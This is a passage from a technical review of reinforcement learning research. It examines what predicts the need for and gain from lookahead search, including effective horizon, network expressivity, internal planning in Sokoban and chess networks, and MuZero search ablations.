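| Is greedy play on random-policy values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
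| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where one step of lookahead over random play was enough, and in 29% of the others.

The team also compared several formulas with the number of steps PPO needed, using only the environments where PPO found an optimal policy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a formula ranked the environments perfectly by difficulty. The last column shows how far a typical prediction was from the actual number of steps.

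| Prediction of PPO's sample needs | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | 31-fold |
| Planning window, T²A^W | 0.69 | 110,000-fold |
| Worst case for the episode length, about T·A^T/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion-fold |
| Deep Q-learning's actual sample needs | 0.77 | 2.3-fold |

The effective horizon ranked tasks by how much data PPO needed about as well as the results of another deep learning algorithm did. For deep Q-learning, the three formulas had correlations of 0.74, 0.58 and 0.15. The values of H are upper limits, because the exact number of rollouts is hard to calculate. For example, a general formula gives 8.5 for a small empty gridworld, while a more careful calculation gives less than 1.64.

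PPO doesn't run GORP, but the two are similar because a new PPO agent acts almost at random. Its first updates therefore favour actions that do well when followed by nearly random play. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the same upper limit on H also bounds how many samples simplified relatives of PPO and deep Q-learning need.

The weak result for episode length, 0.24, comes largely from comparing different games with different cut-offs. BRIDGE often set T according to how quickly a game's states multiplied, so a complicated game could have a very short episode. The result therefore doesn't show that making one game longer leaves its difficulty unchanged.

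The paper's appendix has the data for that comparison, because BRIDGE includes several games at more than one length. The table shows the smallest k that makes greedy play optimal:

| Steps before cut-off | Pong | Breakout | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 70 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 42 | 74 | 39 |
| 200 | – | 105 | 3 |

In Pong and Breakout, longer episodes generally required more lookahead. In Freeway, the required depth k stayed at 1 for episodes of up to 70 steps, jumped to 39 at 100 steps and fell to 3 at 200. One difficult decision is enough to raise k for the whole task, and longer episodes have more chances to contain one. Changing the episode length can also change which actions are worthwhile near the end, which may explain why Freeway's depth fell again.

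These figures are the paper's best evidence that length can increase the need for lookahead. However, they apply to an agent that scores states by random play and must play perfectly. Playing well can require much less lookahead. The team also ran GORP with k = 1 on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. It beat both PPO and deep Q-learning in two games and at least one of them in another three.

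Pong also shows a limitation that Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. With a cut-off of 30 steps, the effective horizon predicted that learning would take about 5 billion steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and deep Q-learning needed fewer than 500,000. The team attributes this to a neural network's ability to learn once how to hit the ball and then reuse the skill, whereas GORP learns each time step separately. The original measure also covers only deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions, and calculating it requires a complete table of the task.

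### Chance and language models

GORP depends on getting back to the same state by repeating the same actions, which doesn't work if the environment is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repeated rollouts with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL, collects episodes that end in random play and trains the network to predict the return from the states and actions in those episodes. It then improves the predictions with k − 1 rounds of value iteration before fixing the policy for the current time step. Because the network generalises, SQIRL doesn't have to visit the same state twice.

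They also defined a version of the measure that doesn't refer to any algorithm. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best and second-best scores under Qᵏ, the *stochastic effective horizon* is

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)),

where the minimum covers only depths at which greedy play is optimal. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, H̄ is 1 + log₄ 100, or about 4.3.

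The team tested SQIRL on the BRIDGE environments with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for deep Q-learning and 26 for GORP. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both deep learning algorithms solved, and none that both failed to solve. This supports the idea that a few steps of lookahead over random play explain much of what those algorithms achieve. But SQIRL's depth and number of episodes were tuned for each environment, while PPO and deep Q-learning were only lightly tuned.

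He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Each token the model writes is an action, only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They prove that choosing the token with the highest value under uniformly random continuation is optimal. The reason is the one given above for goal tasks, and Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan had already proved the result for rewards of 0 and 1. Under random-play scoring, k is therefore 1 for an answer of any length.

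Estimating those values by random typing would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token answers. The practical method, ROVER, represents the values with the parameters of a pre-trained language model and relies on its pre-training to find promising answers. It also samples among high-value tokens instead of always taking the best one, which preserves several routes to a solution. On three sets of competition problems, ROVER raised the share solved in one attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing training methods, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts by 16.8 points. These gains don't directly test the theorem, since ROVER doesn't start from random typing. The model generates its answers token by token without searching ahead, so the lookahead is in the theory behind its training.

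### Better value estimates reduce the depth required

The effective horizon of a task changes if a policy other than random play is used to evaluate the states where the search ends. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the random policy with pre-trained ones in 82 environments, using imitations of human play for Atari and policies trained on other levels for Procgen. They report that the recalculated H accurately predicted how much the number of samples PPO needed changed when it started from the same policies. The planning window doesn't depend on any policy, so it can't change in this way.

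Changing the rewards can also change H without changing the best policy. The team made 77 versions of its gridworlds with extra rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The effective horizon predicted the effect on PPO better than the planning window did, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20. The planning window better predicted the effect on deep Q-learning, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35.

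With exact optimal values, one step of lookahead is enough in any task. The optimal value of a state already includes the best possible future:

V*(s) = max over a of (r + γV*(s′)).

An action that achieves this maximum is optimal, however far away the reward is. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives this as a standard property of V*. In the three-step task with the tempting 0.75, exact values give the right button a score of 1 immediately, so k falls from 3 to 1. A million-move Tower of Hanoi also has k = 1 with exact values.

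Real value estimates contain errors. Suppose an agent's estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, and its model of the environment is exact. Before each action, the agent runs a k-step search like the one in the maze, with V̂ scoring the final state. The possible loss follows in four steps:

1. Using V̂ instead of V* changes the score of any plan by at most γᵏε, because the estimate has weight γᵏ.
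2. The score of the best plan for each first action is therefore also wrong by at most γᵏε.
3. The agent can prefer a worse action only if that action's score is too high, the best action's score is too low, or both. The chosen action is therefore worse by at most 2γᵏε.
4. The agent can lose this much at every decision, and each later loss has one more factor of γ. The total loss is at most 2γᵏε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

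Adding up the series gives

loss ≤ 2γᵏε/(1 − γ).

For k = 1 this is 2γε/(1 − γ), the one-step bound of Singh and Yee that *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* uses as its starting point.

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 × 0.99ᵏ × ε. It is 198ε for one step, 181ε for ten and 73ε for a hundred. The accuracy of the values makes a much larger difference. The table shows how many steps the agent must search to guarantee a total loss of at most 0.1, if each reward lies between 0 and 1:

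| Largest value error ε | Search depth that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100 (every state scored as 0) | 1,215 |
| 0.1 | 528 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 69 |
| 0.0005 | 1 |

Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0005 improves the guarantee as much as searching 298 steps deeper. The discount factor and the task are the same in every row, so the required depth changes only with the error in the values.

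The bound covers the worst case, so an agent may need far less depth. In the five-square maze, the poor estimates are off by up to 0.6. With k = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 9.7, although no agent can lose more than 1 in this maze. Two steps are still enough to choose correctly because, as in the combination lock, errors matter only if they change which option scores highest.

The guarantee also depends on how often the agent replans. If it carries out all k steps of each plan before replanning, it can lose 2γᵏε only once per plan, and the denominator becomes 1 − γᵏ. For γ = 0.99 and k = 100, this reduces the bound from 73ε to about 1.2ε. The main theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* has this denominator, along with terms for an imperfect model and an imperfect search. Following a long plan without replanning is much riskier when the model is wrong.

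For tasks with a fixed episode length and no discount, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a similar result. Its agent calculates values backwards from the end of the episode in blocks of h steps, with an error of at most ε in each update, and then searches h steps ahead when it acts. Over an episode of T steps, the total loss is at most (2T/h)ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 20 for h = 1 and 2 for h = 10. Here a longer episode does increase the depth needed for a given guarantee, because more errors can accumulate. But making the updates ten times as accurate lowers the bound as much as searching ten times as far.

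### Learning cost and gain from search

The effective horizon predicts how much experience an agent needs to learn a good policy, but the BRIDGE results provide little evidence about how much search would help once the agent has learned one. The correlation of 0.81 includes only environments where PPO reached the best possible return, in most cases on every step of a test episode, so search could have added little or nothing to its score in any of them.

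The ten-press tasks show how much the two quantities can differ. GORP needs about 51,000 steps to learn the sparse version and 200 to learn the dense one. Once it has learned either, it replays ten stored presses, and its gain from search is zero.

Before training, the gain from search can even be larger in the task with the smaller effective horizon. An agent that presses buttons at random earns about 1 point out of 10 in the dense version. If it has a simulator and tries one random rollout per button before each press, it earns all 10, a gain of 9. In the sparse version, where H is about 9, the same search finds the reward only about once in 200 attempts. When H is large, this kind of search needs many rollouts, and with only a few it may achieve almost nothing.

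H matters for decision-time search when an agent has a simulator but no useful policy or values. The agent can run GORP's procedure from its current state, using at most T·A^H simulated steps per decision. GORP uses the same calculation for learning, so H alone can't determine whether an agent should do the work in advance or when it acts. As with the 20-press puzzle, the answer depends partly on whether the agent will face the same situation again. Each of the 155 deterministic environments always starts in the same state and responds the same way to the same actions, so an agent can find the right actions once and replay them. This corresponds to N = 1 in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues.

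## Storing good actions in a network or computing them by search

With exact values, an agent needs only one step of lookahead to choose the best action, but it has to store its values or policy in a network with a limited number of neurons and layers. A task can have short rules and still have a best policy that is too complex for a network of reasonable size. In that case, a search that applies the rules can find good actions that the network can't store.

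### Short rules, intricate policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a task of this kind. The state is a binary fraction, 0.b₁b₂b₃…, and the reward at each step is its first digit, b₁. The agent has two actions. *Shift* deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place. *Shift-and-add* does the same, then adds 1 in the L-th place, with a small penalty to the reward, where L is the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

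With γ = 0.75, L is 4 and the fee is about 0.21. A shift moves the fifth digit into fourth place. If that digit is 0, adding turns it into a 1, which reaches the front four steps after the decision and is then worth 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, more than the fee. If the digit is 1, adding turns it into a 0 and carries a 1 to the place before it. That gains at most 0.75³ − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.11, which is less than the fee. So the agent should add exactly when the fifth digit is 0.

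Between 0 and 1, the fifth digit changes every 1/32. The agent should add at 0.40, not at 0.41, and again at 0.44, so the best policy has 32 pieces. In general it has 2^(L+1) pieces, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99, whereas three straight lines are enough to describe each action's effect on the state. A standard network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons computes a function with at most n + 1 straight pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of such pieces a policy needs to achieve even 92% of the best return grows exponentially with L. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore have to be exponentially wide.

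Search reduces what the network has to store. If the agent simulates k steps and scores the final state with a stored function, that function needs only 2^(L−k+1) pieces. For L = 4:

| Steps searched | Action sequences tried | Pieces in the stored function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |

The two right-hand columns always multiply to 32, so a planner that tries every sequence pays in computation exactly what it saves in storage.

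The discount horizon appears in the theorem only because the construction ties the position of the added digit to γ. If γ rises to 0.99 while the moves and the fee stay the same, the discount horizon grows from 4 steps to 100, but the best policy still has 32 pieces. Lookahead depth tracks the digit's position more closely, since a planner that scores every final state as zero must simulate five steps to detect the benefit of adding. But deep lookahead alone doesn't make a policy intricate. In the corridor task of Nidadala and Guthi, the reward can be any number of steps away and the policy is still "go left". The policy in the digit task is intricate because tiny differences in the state decide which action is right. Even that depends on the input format, because a network that received the digits separately would only have to read the fifth one.

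Extra layers also help, because a network could perform the shift several times in successive layers and then read the front digit. Its depth would grow with L while its width stayed small. Dong's team tried a similar deep design, with repeated planning steps built into the layers, and found it hard to train even on a toy task.

The team also found intricate policies in randomly generated tasks with a horizon of 10 steps and rules made of at most four straight pieces per action. In 8.6% of the fully random tasks, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator that favoured more jagged rules, 68.7% of the best policies had more than 1,000. On one task whose best policy had 765 pieces, deep Q-learning fell short of the maximum return even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million trajectories. Adding three steps of search through a learned model brought the return close to the maximum.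 The team attributes the shortfall to the network's limited capacity, but 16,384 neurons can represent far more than 765 pieces, so difficulty in training probably contributed.

On simulated robots, four steps of search helped a humanoid considerably but helped little in simpler environments. The team also looked for a realistic benchmark whose optimal values were too complex for a large network to represent, and did not find one. Once the model-free algorithm SAC had trained for long enough on those benchmarks, adding search no longer improved it, so search had been compensating for incomplete training rather than for too small a network.

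### Hard values and hard policies

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, count logic gates instead of straight pieces. They ask whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can compute a function without growing exponentially as the input gets longer. In their smallest example, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns 1 when every bit is 0. Such a circuit can apply these rules. But it can't compute the value function, because the agent can reach the all-0 state only from a row with an even number of 1s, and by a classic theorem no such circuit can compute whether that number is even or odd.

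The policy is still easy, because the agent can flip any two 1s. An episode lasts n steps and the shortest solution takes up to n/2, but neither length makes it harder to act well, because the agent doesn't need to know whether it will succeed. Neural networks are also better at counting than these circuits. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) points out that a network of fixed depth can represent the values for the main family of tasks that Zhu and colleagues study.

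Feng and Zhong give two harder constructions. In the first, each episode presents a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The agent can give up at once and receive 0.5 at the end, or it can set the variables one at a time and receive 1 if the formula is true. The right first move depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true, which is the 3-SAT problem. This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth and polynomial size makes the right first move for every formula.

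In the second construction, the agent evaluates a logic circuit, one gate per step, and earns a reward if the output is 1. Under similar assumptions, a fixed-depth network can't predict the output in advance, so it can't represent the values. But it can represent the best policy, which only has to choose gates whose inputs are already known.

The formula task is hard because the first move commits the agent before it knows the answer to a combinatorial question. Episode length can't explain why this task's policy is hard to store and the circuit task's is easy, since the formula task lasts n + 2 steps and the circuit task n + 1. Lookahead depth can't explain it either, because a planner without value estimates may have to simulate to the end in both tasks. Search may not make the formula task easier, because the number of possible assignments doubles with every variable.

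### How many layers a plan needs

Of the four measures, solution depth comes closest to appearing directly in these results, in work on how many layers a network needs. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) studies networks, such as transformers and graph neural networks, that apply the same operations to every object or group of objects and so accept problems of any size.

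Their proofs convert a backward search into layers of such a network. The search starts from the goal, finds an action that would achieve it, and treats that action's preconditions as new goals to achieve in a particular order. For example, to clear block B when block A is on top of it, the agent has to clear A, free its hand and lift A.

While the agent works on one precondition, it may have to protect others it has already achieved. The largest number it must protect at once is the problem's *regression width*, which determines how many objects the network has to relate at a time. The width is 1 in the block-stacking problem and 0 in a delivery problem called Logistics, however many objects there are. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it has no fixed limit. A problem with a small regression width can still need a plan with thousands of steps, so the width doesn't measure length.

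The number of layers in this construction grows in proportion to the solution depth, d, the length of the shortest plan, but this is an upper limit. If a simple rule identifies the right action and the order of its preconditions for each goal, the network needs only as many layers as there are goals nested inside one another. That number can be as small as the logarithm of the plan's length.

Mao and colleagues checked the prediction with small networks. On Logistics, they trained on maps of up to about 10 cities and tested on maps of 50. A three-layer network succeeded 23% of the time, and one whose number of layers grew with the map always succeeded. In the block problem, a network of fixed depth cleared the target block every time, but with 50 blocks it took 15.7 steps on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew. The fixed network could succeed by a wasteful method, putting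 loose blocks on the table at random.

A longer solution can require more computation before each action, but a network can do this computation with additional layers, or by reusing the same layers, without a separate planner.

### Sokoban without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on 900,000 four-box levels, using ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. DRC has no simulator or search procedure. Its three layers run three times before every action and keep a memory from one action to the next.

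After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels from the same generator. The comparison included networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm:

| Network | Structure imitates a planner? | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | no | 99% |
| ResNet | no | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | no | 92% |
| I2A | yes, simulated futures | 84% |
| ATreeC | yes, a search tree | 57% |
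| VIN | yes, value iteration | 56% |

Guez and colleagues made the trained Sokoban network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The screen didn't change during the wait, so the extra computation must have helped, even though the middle column makes planning look like a handicap in Sokoban. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

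Explicit search could still do better on the hardest levels. A version of DRC with nine separate layers solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours. The two systems used different networks, so the 14-point difference does not measure the gain from search.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC to study what happens during the wait. Six idle steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it could solve only with the wait, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the other boxes. The trained network also walked in circles before it touched a box, which gave it extra time to compute. When the team made it wait six steps, about three quarters of these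 early circles disappeared.

The shortest solution tended to be longer in levels that needed a longer wait, which is some evidence that solution depth increases the need for internal computation. However, the length of the wait did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. Levels with longer solutions may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a wrong push blocks them.

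A stress test came closer to isolating length. The team adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on zig-zag levels, which are long but straightforward. It solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 up, however long it waited. An external planner might well have solved these levels, and a comparison would then have shown search helping only on long tasks. The cause would have been the network's inability to hold a long route, since the levels contain no difficult choices.

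### Finding the plan and changing it

If a network plays better after a wait, that suggests it is planning but doesn't prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, changed when they ran into an obstacle, and became more accurate while the agent waited. During training, the network began to benefit reliably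 from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a similar probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels where the agent normally took a short route over a longer one. They then altered the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as planned. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

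Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights. The network contains grids of activations, or *channels*, with one value per square. A high value in one channel means that a box on that square will move right, in another that it will move down, and so on. The network builds a route as follows:

1. One set of weights marks the first squares of possible routes, next to boxes and targets.
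2. A second set extends each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, turning corners where necessary.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the team removed the connections responsible for the last step, both routes stayed active. Erasing the memory held in the 59 channels that carry routes cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. When the team multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. Strengthening an internal mechanism was enough to extend the routes without an external planner.

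### Chess in a single pass

Chess programs traditionally search millions of positions, so chess is a demanding test for a network that chooses its move without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would score each legal move. The 15.3 billion scores in the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days to compute on one processor. Stockfish produces its scores by searching, so the network learned from the results of searches done in advance.

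In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain this score. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution, so longer puzzles gave the network more chances to fail.

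Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, with and without tree search. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
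| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

As in the five-square maze, the gain from search depends on what training has already stored in the network. Compared with using the policy network alone, 400 simulations add 39.5 percentage points to AlphaZero's puzzle score but only 11 to Leela's. Compared with using Leela's value network alone, they add 3.7. All these comparisons use the same puzzles, so puzzle length can't explain the differences. The gain on puzzles also shrinks because the scores approach 100%. In tournament games, search still adds 440 rating points to Leela's value network.

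Stored knowledge can also replace an extremely deep search, as in chess *fortresses*, which are defensive positions that the opponent can never break down. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network finds the only move that holds a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. A tree search without that knowledge would find no progress within its search depth, but it couldn't easily rule out a breakthrough a few moves later.

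These networks may nevertheless look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines Leela's policy network on tactical puzzles chosen because they are hard to judge without considering future moves. It mainly uses *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another position and measures the effect on the output. Patching the squares where later moves of the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. The experiments followed one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

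Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves. Its look-ahead distance varies greatly between positions.

### Learned patterns or internal search

A sceptic could reply that these networks have only learned patterns. A chess network could recognise a familiar combination and represent the squares involved without working anything out, and a Sokoban network could have learned what good routes usually look like. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives this view some support. It repeats the lookahead experiments on chess puzzles that the network gets wrong, and reports that learned preferences can override the result of the lookahead.

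The interventions rule out the simplest version of the reply, that the plans are a by-product with no influence on play. Changing the represented route changes what the Sokoban agent does many steps later, and erasing it makes the agent much worse. In chess, interfering with a future square changes the move the network currently rates highest. Representations of the future therefore help cause present actions, at least in the positions tested.

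Whether the process counts as "search" is less settled. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used the word only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. They found little sign of this, and a probe for the value of each plan failed, but they had low confidence in the negative result. The later work on the weights did find rival routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. Even so, the network doesn't appear to score each complete plan. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first, and when the researchers delayed the short route, the agent took the long one.

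Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of internally searching network that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. This depends on treating the strength of a route as an internal objective. Learned patterns and search are also hard to separate in this network, because the weights that extend a route are learned patterns and encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game.

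The label "no search" is therefore unreliable for measuring the benefit of search. Leela's policy network has a rating of 2292 without tree search, but some of its moves depend on lookahead inside the network. The full program's 566-point advantage measures what 400 simulations add to that internal lookahead, rather than the total benefit of looking ahead in chess. Similarly, a trained Sokoban network and an external planner might solve equally many levels because both of them search, so a gap of zero could occur even on a task that demands a great deal of search.

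Detecting search inside the network requires changing the network's own computation as well as switching off the external planner. Idle steps are an easy test for networks with a memory, but they measure only the benefit of extra computation, which was a gain of about 5% for DRC. Erasing the plan comes closer to switching internal search off, and its effect on DRC was more than ten times as large. That effect probably overstates the contribution of search, because the network has had no chance to learn to play without a plan.

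## One planning agent on eight tasks: what predicts the gain from search

If long tasks require search, the gain from search should be larger on tasks with a longer horizon. Hamrick and colleagues ran MuZero with and without search on eight tasks and published the discount factor they used for each, which allows a rough check. In three of the tasks, the agent controls a simulated body (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The others are the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small Pac-Man imitation called Minipacman, Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board.

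MuZero was a leading algorithm when the study appeared in 2020, and newer agents have since produced very different gains on similar tasks. Hamrick's team studied what planning contributes to MuZero but didn't relate the gains to task length, so any conclusion about horizons is an inference from their results.

### How MuZero chooses an action

MuZero's network has three parts. The first converts the agent's observations into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value estimate.

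Before each action, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. In each simulation, it

1. starts from the current state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest search score at every state;
2. stops at the first action it hasn't tried before and adds the resulting state to the tree;
3. uses the predicted rewards and the new state's value estimate to update Q, the average return, for every action on the path.

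The search score is approximately

Q + 1.25 · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where Q is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P is the probability that the policy gives the action, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the search has tried action A eight times and action B once. A has P = 0.8 and Q = 0.5, so it scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. B has P = 0.2 and Q = 0.6, so it scores 0.6 + 0.375 = 0.975, and the search tries B next.

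When the simulations run out, the agent samples an action, favouring those the search visited most. The policy is also trained to match these visit counts. The budget was 10 simulations per action in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

### Removing search from learning, data and action

MuZero uses search to calculate learning targets, to choose actions while it gathers training data, and to choose actions when tested. Hamrick's team removed these uses in different combinations. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full agent on the same task.

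| Version | Learning targets | Actions in training | Actions when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step lookahead | no search | no search | 46.7 |
| Data | one-step lookahead | search | no search | 66.7 |
| Learn | search | no search | no search | 68.5 |
| Learn+Data | search | search | no search | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | search | search | search | 100 |

Search during training raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and search at test time accounted for the rest of the gain. Results varied widely by task. The Learn version scored about 0 on Acrobot, and the Data version scored 0 on Sokoban. The Learn version earned reward on Acrobot when the model was also trained to predict observations, so a poor model had been part of the problem.

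The gain from search is the difference between full MuZero and Learn+Data, which train in the same way. The two also differ in how randomly they act. Learn+Data samples actions from the network's policy, while the full agent samples them from its visit counts, and a setting that changes during training makes it increasingly favour the most-visited action. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from less random choices rather than from looking ahead.

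### Equal horizons, unequal gains

| Task | γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Episode length | Score without search | Score with search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 | 203 | 620 | 67.4 |
| Go | −1 | – | not reported | 40% | 72% | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 | 692 | 788 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 0.99 | 100 | not reported | 85% | 97% | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.995 | 200 | not reported | 41,960 | 45,347 | 7.5 |
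| Cheetah | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 | 840 | 886 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 0.97 | 33 | not reported | 300 | 310 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 0.995 | 200 | not reported | 29,970 | 29,917 | −0.3 |

The scores are medians over several training runs, and the gains are on the scale from 0 to 100. MuZero's overall gain of 7.4 points comes from a separate test of saved agents on every task except Go. The episode lengths come from *dm_control* (2020), which documents the collection containing Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. These tasks have no natural end, so evaluation uses fixed episodes of 1,000 time steps.

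The clearest comparison is among Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid, which have the same discount factor, episode length, search budget and number of training updates. Acrobot's gain is still 13 times Cheetah's, so neither the discount factor nor the episode length can explain the difference.

The discount factor also predicts the gain from search poorly across the other tasks. Among the seven tasks other than Go, the rank correlation between γ and the gain is only about 0.2. Sokoban, for example, has half the discount horizon of Ms. Pacman, Cheetah and Hero but a larger gain than any of them.

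Go's discount factor of −1 has nothing to do with delay. The same network plays both sides and always estimates the value for the player about to move. A position that is worth 1 to one player is worth −1 to the opponent, so the sign has to flip at every move:

V(s) = r + (−1) · V(s′).

If the last move wins the game, the position before it is worth 1 to the winner. One move earlier the loser is about to play, so the value is −1, and the sign keeps alternating further back. The reward never shrinks in size, so Go is effectively undiscounted, although the formula 1/(1 − γ) with γ = −1 would give a horizon of half a step. Counting Go as the task with the longest discount horizon would raise the rank correlation to about 0.4, largely because of that one game.

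Solution depth, d, can't be compared across these tasks. Sokoban is the only one with a clear shortest solution, and the study doesn't report that solution's length. Cheetah has to keep running, Ms. Pacman has to keep scoring, and a winning sequence in Go depends on the opponent's replies.

Acrobot's large gain may come from its sparse rewards or its small number of actions, though neither feature led to a large gain on every task. The agent must swing a double pendulum upright and balance it, with rewards only near the goal. Hero also has sparse rewards, but search didn't help there. Acrobot has only five possible actions at each step, so 50 simulations can try each one several times, while Humanoid has 21 joints with five settings each, or about 480 trillion combinations. Minipacman also has five actions but gained only 3.2 points.

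MuZero's policy for Acrobot may have been weak. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), the model-free algorithm D4PG scored 416 on the same task without search, twice as much as MuZero's network alone. The two algorithms were trained differently and had different action sets, but the result shows that an agent can do much better on Acrobot without search than MuZero's gain suggests.

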